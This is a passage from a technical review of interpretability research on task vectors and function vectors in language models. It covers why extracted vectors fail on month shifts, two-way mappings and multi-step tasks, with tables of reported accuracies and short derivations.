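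The variety of months in a prompt could affect the vector through averaging, given the weighted sum over examples in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. Whatever is peculiar to one month has a good chance of cancelling out when the prompt contains nine different months, but much of it stays when three months are repeated several times.

However, all four failing sets are runs of consecutive months and the nine-month set isn't, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of using consecutive months. A set such as January, April, July and October would have as little variety as the other four-month sets, but its months wouldn't be consecutive. If its vectors had a positive margin, the number of distinct months couldn't be the whole explanation.

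The number of distinct months also doesn't explain all of the variation. January to April and September to December both average 3.0 distinct months per prompt, but their margins are −0.70 and −0.94. This may be because pairs that start late in the year more often run into the next year. Over the nine shifts in the margin, 33 of the 36 pairs that start between September and December do so, compared with 3 of 36 for January to April. The margins for the two six-month ranges differ in the same direction.

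Llama 3.1 8B, a related model, has difficulty going past December. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it in words which month comes a given number of months after another. It answered 82% correctly for shifts of up to a year, and most errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the year. To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the intermediate result from month questions into ordinary sums, the model often produced the correct total, even for month questions it had answered wrongly.

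They also found the size of the shift in a separate part of the hidden state at the last token, where they could change it without changing the starting month. A close relative of the model in the forum study can therefore represent $k$ separately from the starting month when the question states $k$. This result does not show whether it also does so when it has to infer $k$ from examples.

### Other layers and strengths

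A poor choice of layer or strength is unlikely to explain why these vectors failed. The researchers tried 672 combinations of the two with the failing vectors, and none gave a positive margin. The best reached 0.00.

They didn't vary the number of token positions they intervened on, which leaves one possible remedy untested. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), replacing activations at one position never transferred the task, while replacing them at several positions about 30% of the way through the model succeeded 96% of the time. Todd and Hendel both got good results from a single position, so intervening at several is evidently not always necessary.

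Hendel's extraction method offered no useful comparison, because its vectors had a negative margin for every set of months, including the full set, and had no effect on the middle shifts. The evidence that vectors can carry the wrong task therefore comes from a single forum post about one small model, one family of tasks and one extraction method that worked. A second family of tasks didn't qualify for the geometric analysis, and the researchers plan to repeat the variety experiment on another family.

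### A pull towards a familiar task

The researchers suggest that a prompt with only three distinct inputs leaves the task underdetermined, so the vector carries the closest well-known alternative. Adjacent months are a familiar pairing. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together in text falls roughly exponentially as the interval between them grows. Naming the next or previous item in a sequence is also a standard function-vector task. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) tested 36 possible transfers of an operation between ordered sets and confirmed only one, a change from next item to previous item. The only other operation tested was reflection, so the results provide little evidence about longer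 shifts.

For any shift from 2 to 10, every example pair contradicts the adjacent-month rule, so the examples are not ambiguous. This differs from the earlier prompts, in which some examples fit two rules. Since the model infers the correct task from the prompt, any ambiguity about the task must be in the vector.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied how models handle familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of biased dice, where each task is a different set of odds. Three common tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 rare ones shared the rest. For a common task, the hidden state contains a blend of known task vectors,

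$$\sum_k \beta_k\,\theta_k, \qquad \beta_k \approx P(\text{task } k \mid \text{sequence so far})$$

where $\theta_k$ is the vector of task $k$. The model effectively retrieves a task it already knows. With many rare tasks in training, it also learns to infer new tasks from the sequence itself, and it does this in a part of the hidden state almost at right angles to the known task vectors. In the dice experiment, weakening the new-task part removed 96% of what the model gained from context on new tasks but only 4% on common ones. Interfering with the known task vectors wiped out the gain on common tasks and cost new ones 12%.

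Retrieval favours common tasks, but contrary evidence should quickly overcome that preference. Suppose that the adjacent-month rule starts out 99 times as likely as a shift of five. Suppose also that a pair such as "September: February" has a probability of 0.9 under the shift and 0.01, as an error, under the adjacent-month rule. After $n$ distinct pairs, the odds in favour of the adjacent-month rule are

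$$99\times\left(\frac{0.01}{0.9}\right)^n$$

The odds are about even after one pair and roughly 1 to 80 against after two. Three distinct months should be more than enough, so retrieval alone doesn't predict the wrong vectors.

The second mode fits somewhat better. Yan and colleagues tested 12 pretrained language models on familiar word tasks and artificial variants, such as writing a word twice. In 11 of the models, the hidden states for the variants lay largely outside the space of the familiar task vectors. If the hidden states for a shift of five also lie largely outside that space, extraction could miss the shift of five but keep a weaker component for adjacent months. The model would then do the task correctly when given the examples but not when given the vector, as in the forum study. But vectors from the full set carried the same unfamiliar shifts reasonably well, so the loss would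 also have to depend on the variety of inputs in the prompt.

Yan and colleagues' experiments don't address that condition, because the diversity they varied was the number of tasks in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) varied the same thing and also found that training on more tasks moved models from memorised tasks to general inference. Yan and colleagues didn't intervene on the hidden states of pretrained models, so their evidence from those models is observational. The month study didn't test the link to familiar tasks either. A first step would be to measure whether the shift vectors move closer to the vectors for "next month" and "previous month" as the prompts contain fewer distinct months.

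## Two-way mappings and the limit of a single vector

A shift of six months sends March to September and September to March, so one rule covers both directions. Other prompts combine a mapping with its inverse, and the model has to choose the direction that fits the query. After "a: A, B: b, c: C, D:", the answer is "d", because the examples swap upper and lower case. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong and colleagues built eight such tasks from letter case, translation and grammar. They call these bijection tasks, after the mathematical term for a one-to-one mapping that reaches every output. Each query has exactly one right answer, unlike in prompts that mix conflicting rules. The paper's theory predicts that a task vector will fail on these tasks.

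### One demonstration in place of many

The theory concerns small transformers with linear attention. An ordinary attention head exponentiates its scores and rescales them to sum to one, while a linear head uses the raw scores, which makes the mathematics manageable. Each training prompt contains pairs $y_i = W x_i$, with a new random matrix $W$ for every prompt, and the model has to apply the same $W$ to the query. An arrow token, initially empty, sits between each input and its output.

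Dong and colleagues worked out a set of weights on which training can settle. With these weights, the first layer fills the arrows with blends of all the demonstrations. Apart from scale factors, the last arrow then holds the pair

$$\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

where $\beta_i$ is the weight of demonstration $i$. This state is the task vector. After injection into a prompt that has only a query, the later layers have a single demonstration to work from, with input $\bar x$ and output $\bar y$.

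Those layers carry out a form of gradient descent on the squared error. One step, starting from a matrix of zeros, gives these estimates of $W$ (again apart from scale):

$$W_{\text{few-shot}} = \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{vector}} = \bar y\,\bar x^{\top}$$

The first estimate multiplies each output by its own input and then sums the results. The second sums the inputs and the outputs separately, so it loses the information about which output belonged to which input.

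The blends don't make the trained model more accurate, since it can read the demonstrations directly. They become useful if training randomly deletes tokens, because a blend then serves as a backup copy. In Llama-7B, Dong and colleagues found a similar flow of information just before the layer where injection works best. The last arrow there draws on the outputs of all the demonstrations, and later ones count for more. The weighted sums that Wang and colleagues found in function vectors also fit this part of the theory.

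The first version of the paper, from 2025, called the idea the Linear Combination Conjecture. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 renamed it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and described the single demonstration as "distilled" from the originals, so the conjecture no longer requires a weighted sum. This change doesn't affect the predicted failure, which requires only a single demonstration, however the model forms it. The accuracies on two-way tasks appear to be the same in both versions.

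### Why one demonstration can't produce a swap

A matrix has rank one if it can be written as $ab^{\top}$ for nonzero vectors $a$ and $b$. Such a matrix maps any input $x$ to $(b^{\top}x)\,a$, a multiple of $a$, so all its outputs lie on one line. The estimate $\bar y\,\bar x^{\top}$ has this form.

For letter case, let $(1,0)$ stand for lowercase and $(0,1)$ for uppercase, and ignore which letter it is. One demonstration in each direction, with both in the prompt, gives

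$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the two cases, as it should, and has rank two. In an equal blend, both $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the estimate becomes

$$\bar y\,\bar x^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

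A query in either case now produces $(0.25, 0.25)$, a tie. An unequal blend doesn't help. If six of ten demonstrations go from lowercase to uppercase, then $\bar x = (0.6, 0.4)$ and $\bar y = (0.4, 0.6)$. A lowercase query gives $(0.24, 0.36)$ and an uppercase query gives $(0.16, 0.24)$. Uppercase scores higher both times, which is right for the lowercase query but wrong for the uppercase one.

The general result takes only a few lines. Suppose that a rank-one matrix $W$ swaps two nonzero vectors, so that $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both $x$ and $y$ are outputs of $W$, so they lie on the same line and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

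$$x = Wy = W(cx) = c\,Wx = c\,y = c^2 x$$

So $c^2 = 1$, and $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. Both cases are possible, since $W = xx^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ to itself and $-W$ maps it to $-x$. Dong and colleagues therefore expected task vectors to fail on two-way tasks in general, but to succeed at copying, where $y = x$, and perhaps at antonyms, if opposite words have opposite vectors.

### The test in Llama-7B

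They extracted each vector from a prompt with ten demonstrations and reported accuracy at the layer where injection worked best. The last column of the table is an added calculation of the accuracy to expect if half the queries go each way and, with the vector injected, the model picks the direction at random. It equals half the average of the vector's two one-way accuracies.

| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Few-shot, two-way | Vector, two-way | Direction left to chance |
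|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Present and past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Present and past participle | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
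| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Copying | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 | – |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 | – |

The letter-case task gives the clearest result. With the demonstrations in the prompt, the model makes no mistakes. With the vector, it does well in each direction separately but gets little more than half the answers right on the two-way task. It usually produces the correct letter, but the case is unreliable. In seven of the eight mixed tasks, the vector's accuracy is within ten points of chance.

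That figure doesn't show whether the direction is random or fixed. A vector that always produced capitals would also score about half, like the hypothetical antonym vector that carried the low-end rule. In the two-coordinate example, the fixed direction follows the majority of the demonstrations. Scoring lowercase and uppercase queries separately, with prompts that contain different proportions of each, would test this prediction.

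The other tasks are weaker evidence because their demonstrations often fail to convey the two-way rule. For present and past tense, few-shot accuracy is 0.98 and 0.99 in the separate directions but only 0.52 when they are combined. The model would have scored 0.49 by choosing the direction at random. It hardly follows the two-way rule even with the demonstrations in the prompt, so the vector has little of the rule to lose. The vector's accuracy is still 19 points below the combined few-shot accuracy, but letter case and the "-ing" forms give a much cleaner comparison.

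The two exceptions have a simpler explanation than rank. "Repeat the input" and "give the opposite" apply to every query in the same way, whereas translating between English and French requires the model to identify the input language first. The exceptions therefore don't distinguish the rank-one theory from the idea that a single vector encodes a rule with two branches poorly.

### From the linear model to a real one

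Taken literally, the rank-one limit would rule out many tasks besides two-way ones. All the outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line, so it can't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" unless the vectors for the two capitals lie on the same line. Yet the task vector capitalised 91% of letters correctly. Copying has the same problem, because a matrix that leaves many independent vectors unchanged must have a high rank. The proof permits a rank-one matrix to copy or reverse a single pair, but the exceptions in Llama-7B cover a whole alphabet and a list of adjectives.

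Dong and colleagues' check in small linear transformers doesn't resolve this. They found that the vector performed about as well as one demonstration, but they tested it only on rank-one matrices $W$, for which one demonstration can be enough.

The theory might still describe part of what happens in Llama-7B. One mechanism could select the form of the answer while others supply the letter, as the two-coordinate example assumes. That would explain a correct letter in the wrong case, but the linear model does not establish that such a split exists.

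Real models also have nonlinear layers after the point of injection, and these can do more with a vector than a linear model can. Todd and colleagues use antonyms to make this point. Suppose that a fixed vector $v$, added to the embedding of a word, gave the embedding of its antonym. For "big" and "small",

$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big}$$

Adding the equations gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ is zero and the two words have the same embedding. *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (2020) proves a general version for relations that return to their starting point when repeated, such as "next weekday" after seven steps or "next month" after twelve. But function vectors do produce antonyms, so they can't work merely as offsets between words. They also fail at late layers, with the sharpest drop in the largest models. Todd and colleagues conclude from these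 two findings that the vectors trigger a nonlinear computation.

Yang, Cho and colleagues found, on the other hand, that injected vectors pass through the later layers in a largely linear way, which might seem to support the simplified theory. Their finding concerns how the output changes with the vector, whereas the rank-one argument concerns how the answer changes with the query. The first relationship can be linear without limiting the second. A toy model with a single number $\theta$ as its task vector illustrates this:

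$$f(x;\theta) = (1-\theta)\,x + \theta\,Sx$$

Here $S$ is the swap matrix from above and is part of the model's weights. For a fixed query, the output is linear in $\theta$. Setting $\theta = 0$ copies the input and $\theta = 1$ swaps the cases, so one number is enough to select a rank-two mapping that the model already has. Whether a single vector can encode a two-way task therefore depends on whether the later layers have the necessary operations in a form that the vector can select.

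The letter-case result shows that extracting a vector from a hidden state fails on this task, but a single vector obtained another way might still work. Training a vector by gradient descent on two-way letter case, with the method of Yang, Cho and colleagues, would test this. If the trained vector reached 100%, a single vector would be large enough for the task, and the extracted vector would have failed because it was missing information.

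Comparing the vector with real demonstrations tests the single-demonstration conjecture more directly. In Llama-13B, Dong and colleagues measured an average accuracy across all their tasks of 72.3% with the vector, 58.1% with one demonstration and 72.9% with two. On grammar tasks, the vector did slightly better than three demonstrations (85.2% against 84.0%). On two-way tasks, it reached 50.7%, between one demonstration (44.8%) and two (56.5%). The vector's advantage over one demonstration therefore falls from 14.2 percentage points across all tasks to 5.9 on two-way tasks, where one demonstration can show only one direction.

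### Several vectors in one prompt

If one vector acts like one demonstration, several should act like several. Dong and colleagues tried this on prompts that still contain a few demonstrations. A prompt with $N$ demonstrations has $N+1$ arrows, including the one after the query. They extracted $N+1$ vectors from different ten-example prompts and replaced the state at every arrow, whereas the usual method replaces only the last. Accuracy on two-way tasks in Llama-13B was as follows:

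| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | One vector | Vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add 1.3 to 2.1 points, about as much as the results vary between repeated trials. The gains in Pythia-12B are all below one point. In most rows, one more demonstration in the prompt helps more than vectors at all the other arrows. On translation, the extra vectors slightly lower accuracy in several settings.

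Dong and colleagues attribute the small gains to the fact that a language model processes text from left to right. Only the last arrow can draw on the entire prompt, so they argue that the model relies on it most. They cite an experiment by Hendel and colleagues in which a vector at the last token overrode demonstrations of another task.

The linear theory suggests a second reason, which is that the vectors are too similar. Suppose that one vector comes from a prompt with six lowercase-to-uppercase demonstrations out of ten, and another from a prompt with four. Adding their matrices gives

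$$\begin{pmatrix}0.24&0.16\\0.36&0.24\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.24&0.36\\0.16&0.24\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.48&0.52\\0.52&0.48\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum has rank two and favours the right answer for both kinds of query, but only by 0.52 to 0.48. In the linear model, vectors from one-way prompts would do much better, because one vector for capitalising and one for the reverse add up to the exact swap. Trying the same sum in a real model would test whether the vectors fail because there are too few of them or because they are too similar.

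Tikhonov and colleagues found several vectors in complex tasks, each belonging to one part of a task. Two-way tasks differ because they have a single step whose direction varies.

### Task operators

Another approach is to store how the demonstrations change each attention head. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from the way a head divides its attention. Let $u$ be the head's output with the demonstrations in the prompt, and $u'$ what it would be if the head could read only the remaining tokens. Then

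$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $w$ is the share of attention on those remaining tokens, and $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations. If 70% of the attention goes to the demonstrations, $w$ is 0.3. The equation is exact for ordinary attention because the shares add up to one.

The exact values of $w$ and $b$ differ from query to query. To make them reusable, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues average them over 32 queries without using the correct answers. The averages for all heads and layers form the task operator. On a new zero-shot prompt, the operator scales each head's output by $w$ and shifts it by $b$, so the size of the change depends on what the head has computed from the query. The operator has separate sets of values for the fixed words of the prompt, the content of the query and the tokens of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, each set contains about 132,000 numbers, compared with 4,096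 for a task vector.

The operator comes much closer to few-shot accuracy than single vectors do on tasks that require close attention to the input. These are results for Qwen3-8B with eight demonstrations:

| Task | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Uppercase | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a sequence | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
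| Removing duplicates | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |

The scaling isn't the only reason for the improvement. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on reversal fell from 39.1% to 7.8% when the researchers applied both $w$ and $b$ to only the fixed words of the prompt, so reaching the query and answer tokens evidently mattered more than the scaling there. Keeping only the shift $b$ gave 0% on translation, but that result doesn't hold for all fixed vectors, since the ordinary task vector reached 43.8% in the same model.

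The operator's accuracy also moves towards few-shot accuracy when that means getting worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaging over 32 queries instead of 8 lowered its accuracy at reversing sequences from 56.3% to 51.6%, closer to the few-shot 48.4%. On removing duplicates, the same change raised accuracy from 19.5% to 28.1%, closer to the few-shot 37.5%. A faithful replacement for the demonstrations should follow few-shot accuracy in both directions, at least on average.

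None of the eight tasks in the comparison is presented as two-way, so the comparison doesn't show whether the operator overcomes the limit on letter case. Averaging could make this difficult. When the demonstrations are in the prompt, a head can read from one group of examples for lowercase queries and from another for uppercase ones, which gives two different values of $b$. The operator stores only their average. The factor $w$ can't restore the difference by itself, because it is the same for both kinds of query and never negative. Later layers might still recover the direction from the query, since the operator acts throughout the network.

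## Tasks made of several steps or parts

A two-way task has one step, whose direction depends on the query. Other tasks need several steps, such as finding the last country in a list and then naming its capital. When a vector fails on such a task, the model may be unable to do the task even with examples in the prompt, or it may do the task well from examples while the vector extracted from them has lost part of the task. Researchers also try to build the vector for a combined task by adding vectors for simpler tasks, and the sum can fail even when the extracted vector works. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to measure accuracy with the examples, with the extracted vector and with the sum.

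### Adding and subtracting function vectors

Todd and colleagues measured all three on lists of words. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the correct answers to four of their tasks are:

| | Copy | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| First | Italy | Rome |
| Last | France | Paris |

They extracted a function vector for each task, then built a second vector for Last-Capital out of the other three:

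$$v^{*}_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

The formula makes sense if each vector is the sum of a part $s$ for the position and a part $t$ for the operation. In that case,

$$(s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}}) + (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}}) - (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}}) = s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}}$$

The change from First-Copy to Last-Copy is then the same as the change from First-Capital to Last-Capital, and the four vectors form the corners of a parallelogram. If the true Last-Capital vector also contains something specific to that combination, the sum will not include it.

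Todd and colleagues did the same for other operations, this time counting all queries, including those the model gets wrong even when given examples. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on six operations. The fifth column, calculated for this report, is the extracted vector's accuracy divided by few-shot accuracy. The last column repeats the accuracy of each operation's vector on single words.

| Operation on the last word | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Summed vector | Extracted ÷ ten examples | Vector on single words |
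|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 47% | 83% |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 20% | 20% |
| French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 36% | 45% |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 8% | 48% |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 70% | 71% |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 31% | 47% |

For capitals, the sum reaches almost twice the few-shot accuracy. GPT-J can evidently name the last country's capital much more often than it does after ten examples, so its low few-shot score is partly due to failing to infer the task from them. On at least 28 of every 100 queries, the sum must lead to a right answer where the examples lead to a wrong one, so it works better than the examples but does not faithfully reproduce their effect.

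On the past-tense task, by contrast, the model does well from examples, but both vectors lose most of that ability. The list format doesn't seem to be the problem, because GPT-J's past-tense vector recovers only about 20% on single words too. Antonyms and capitals, however, lose much more on lists than on single words. These comparisons are rough because the single-word figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with examples.

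Translation into French is the only one of the six operations on which the sum does worse than the extracted vector. The wrong answers would help explain why. If the model repeated the last word in English, the sum would have lost the translation, and if it gave the French for the first word, the sum would have lost the position. Todd and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, so either is possible.

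Results from two larger models show that these losses aren't fixed properties of the tasks:

| Model and task | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Summed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, capital city | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B, past tense | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 13B, French | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B, capital city | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 70B, past tense | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
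| Llama 2 70B, French | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The past-tense loss almost disappears in the 70-billion-parameter model, so a single vector can start both steps of that task. The French loss remains, but Todd and colleagues note that this model's French vector is also weak on single words. At least part of the French loss therefore comes from the vector itself, not from combining it with a position.

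Todd and colleagues tested eight operations in each of the three models. The sum beat the extracted vector in 17 of the 24 cases, tied in three and did worse in four, though many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Todd and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic may work because choosing a word and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms, and they conclude that function vectors combine "to some extent". *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026), which finds similar analogies among changes to a model's weights, omits that qualification and describes the result as simple analogies that trigger the right procedures for new tasks. The French and antonym results don't support such a general reading.

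### Answers with several parts

The list tasks end in a single answer, but in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that require several answers. In one task, the model has to give an antonym, a capital and a French translation, turning "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes". They extracted task vectors at the colon before the answer, from prompts with eight examples, in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

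On these mixed tasks, the vector typically produced the first answer and then stopped working. The test queries were ones the model answered correctly in every part when the prompt included the examples, so the loss comes from the vector. The vector sometimes kept working longer when the whole answer followed one rule, as in some tasks that repeat an operation or rearrange a list.

To find the missing parts, Li and colleagues copied the hidden state at a comma inside the answer in the few-shot prompt and injected it at the matching comma in a prompt without examples. The next part of the answer was correct 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, but any later parts were correct less than 2% of the time. Injecting the colon's vector at the comma hardly ever worked. The model seems to form a usable vector for each part shortly before producing it, so a vector from the colon misses the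 later parts however many examples come before it. The comma vectors still did worse than vectors for the same operations as separate tasks, and Li and colleagues suspect that the full information is spread over the colon and the commas.

Li and colleagues consider their comma results consistent with those of Tikhonov and colleagues, whose complex tasks also relied on a separate vector for each part. An average over many kinds of task can therefore include both tasks that fit into one vector and tasks that cannot.

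A test that scores only the first word would miss this loss, because the vector from the "upper, Greece, artists" prompts could act as a plain antonym vector and still get full marks for "lower". Li and colleagues found that antonym vectors from mixed prompts were close in direction to ordinary antonym vectors but distinguishable from them. The difference might be information about the later parts, or it might only reflect the other words in the prompt, so comparing directions doesn't show whether the vector keeps the later parts.

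A classifier trained on hidden states would be misleading in another way. Li and colleagues could identify the task nearly perfectly from the states at almost every formatting token after the first example, but injecting the states from most of those tokens had little or no effect. At most of these positions, the information is present but not in a form that makes the model carry out the task on a new prompt.

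Some tasks with a one-word answer also need several steps. To count the colours in "snake, gold, indigo", for example, the model has to check each word and keep a total. The Gemma models improved at counting colours and fruit as the number of examples grew, but task vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. The intermediate results may be spread over several tokens and layers. It is also possible that overwriting the hidden state deletes results the model has already computed for the new query. Function vectors avoid that problem because they are added to the hidden state, but in Qwen3 models they showed the same main limits as task vectors. (In Gemma 3, Li and colleagues couldn't get function vectors to work on zero-shot prompts at all.)

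### Negation words and their scope

Understanding a negated sentence also has two parts, finding the negation word and working out its scope, which is the words it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope runs from "call" to "often". Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether vectors carry each part. To test systematicity, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar pieces, they used sentences whose word combinations didn't appear in the examples. They worked with GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, and kept only sentences that the model handled correctly with ten examples.

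With a vector injected at the best layers, GPT-J found the negation word about 90% of the time and Qwen3-4B about 80%. Yanaka and Yamamoto take this as evidence of a faithful vector, but a simpler explanation is that the vector only makes "not" more likely. Always answering "not" would be correct for 64.7% of all the test sentences, slightly more than either model manages with examples (62.0% and 64.3%). Such a vector could therefore score very well, especially if "not" was more common in the sentences that passed the filter than in the rest. Scoring sentences with "no" and "n't" separately would show whether the vector encodes the task or only favors its most common answer.

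For scope, accuracy with the vectors was between 0% and 50%. Few-shot accuracy on the unfiltered sentences shows how much the models had learned from the examples:

| Form of the answer | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out the negation word and its scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Repeat the sentence with the scope in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
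| Mark every token with 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

The simple rule assumes that the scope always continues to the end of the sentence. Qwen3-4B clearly beats this rule on the first two forms, so it learned something about scope from the examples that the vectors mostly did not carry. Both models did much worse than the rule when they had to give the last word. There, they hadn't learned the task from their examples, so a better vector would not have helped. The same is true of GPT-J's bracketed answers.

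The first two forms also need answers that are several tokens long, which could cause the same kind of loss as in the mixed tasks. Yanaka and Yamamoto tried to prevent this by adding the function vector at every token of the answer. The function vector still had little effect on scope, and task vectors generally did better.

### Sums of other kinds of vectors

A different kind of sum works fairly well in models that take images as well as text. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, extracted task vectors for single attributes of objects, such as colour and shape. They then added two of them for questions about both attributes, such as whether a picture contains a red cube:

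$$\theta_{\text{sum}} = \theta_{\text{colour}} + \theta_{\text{shape}}$$

In IDEFICS-8B, average accuracy over ten pairs of attributes was 73.5% with three examples in the prompt, 68.5% with the vector extracted from the combined task, and 66.5% with the sum of the two attributes' separate vectors. Sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors scored 38.6%, so it matters which vectors are added. But the paper's sample questions have yes-or-no answers. If these are evenly split, guessing would score 50%, and the sum would beat guessing by 16.5 points, compared with 27.9 points over the random sums. Results for individual pairs also varied a lot between runs.

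Adding a third attribute didn't always lower the score. For colour, size and material, the sum scored 0.96 and the extracted vector 0.86. For shape, colour and position, the sum scored 0.52 and the extracted vector 0.77.

These vectors are more alike than the accuracies suggest. Across the middle and later layers of IDEFICS-8B, the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.83 with the extracted vector, but even random sums had 0.62 to 0.71, so much of each vector must be common to all the attribute tasks. A plain sum includes that common part twice, while Todd's formula includes it once because it adds two vectors and subtracts a third. The doubling might strengthen the plain sum's effect or push it too far, so a fair comparison should also test the extracted vector at a higher strength.

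The evidence from trained vectors is also positive. Yang, Cho and colleagues used gradient descent to train one vector for translating English words into French and another for turning masculine words into feminine ones. They added the two and tested the sum on words that needed both changes, such as "actor", which should become "actrice". Llama 3.1 8B was considerably more accurate with the sum than with examples of the combined task. Translation into French can therefore probably be part of a sum, though the model and the task differ from those in Todd's experiments. As with other trained vectors, we can learn little from this result about what examples leave in the model.

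All three kinds of sum have something in common that makes them easier than many multi-step tasks: the order of the steps doesn't matter. The capital of the last country is the same as the last item in a list of capitals. "Actor" leads to "actrice" whether the model changes the gender first or the language first, and a red cube is both red and a cube in either order. For other tasks the order changes the answer. Adding 10 to 5 and then doubling gives 30, while doubling first gives 20. Yet

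$$v_{\text{add 10}} + v_{\text{double}} = v_{\text{double}} + v_{\text{add 10}}$$

so the same vector would have to produce both answers. At best, the model could follow one default order. This matters for anyone who hopes to combine vectors for several of a user's preferences, where one preference may have to take priority over another. An extracted vector doesn't have this limitation, because examples of the combined task show the order.

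### What models can combine from examples

None of these vectors can inherit a skill that the examples didn't bring out. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured how often models fail at a combined task although they can do its steps. One of their tasks goes from a book to its author and then to the author's year of birth. For each item, they tested each step and the whole task with separate prompts of ten examples. The "compositionality gap" is the share of items on which the model gets the whole task wrong, out of those on which it gets every step right:

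$$\text{gap} = P(\text{whole task wrong} \mid \text{every step right})$$

Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, had a smaller gap. It was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly. These models are now at least a year old, so the figures don't describe the best current systems. But researchers usually extract vectors from small open models that answer without intermediate work, and we should expect a large gap in those.

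Khandelwal and Pavlick also decoded hidden states to see whether the intermediate answer appeared. When Llama 3 3B had to give the Spanish word for an antonym, the English antonym usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared, even when the year was correct. The model seems to do some two-step tasks in two steps and others directly. It tended to work directly when the offset from an input's embedding to its answer's vector was roughly the same for every input.

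This matters for vector arithmetic because adding step vectors relies on the model's ability to run the steps separately. If the model goes straight from films to years, the sum of a film-to-director vector and a director-to-year vector may not trigger that direct route, so it could fail on a task that the model does well from examples. A vector extracted from examples of the whole task might still work, since it would only need to select the direct route.

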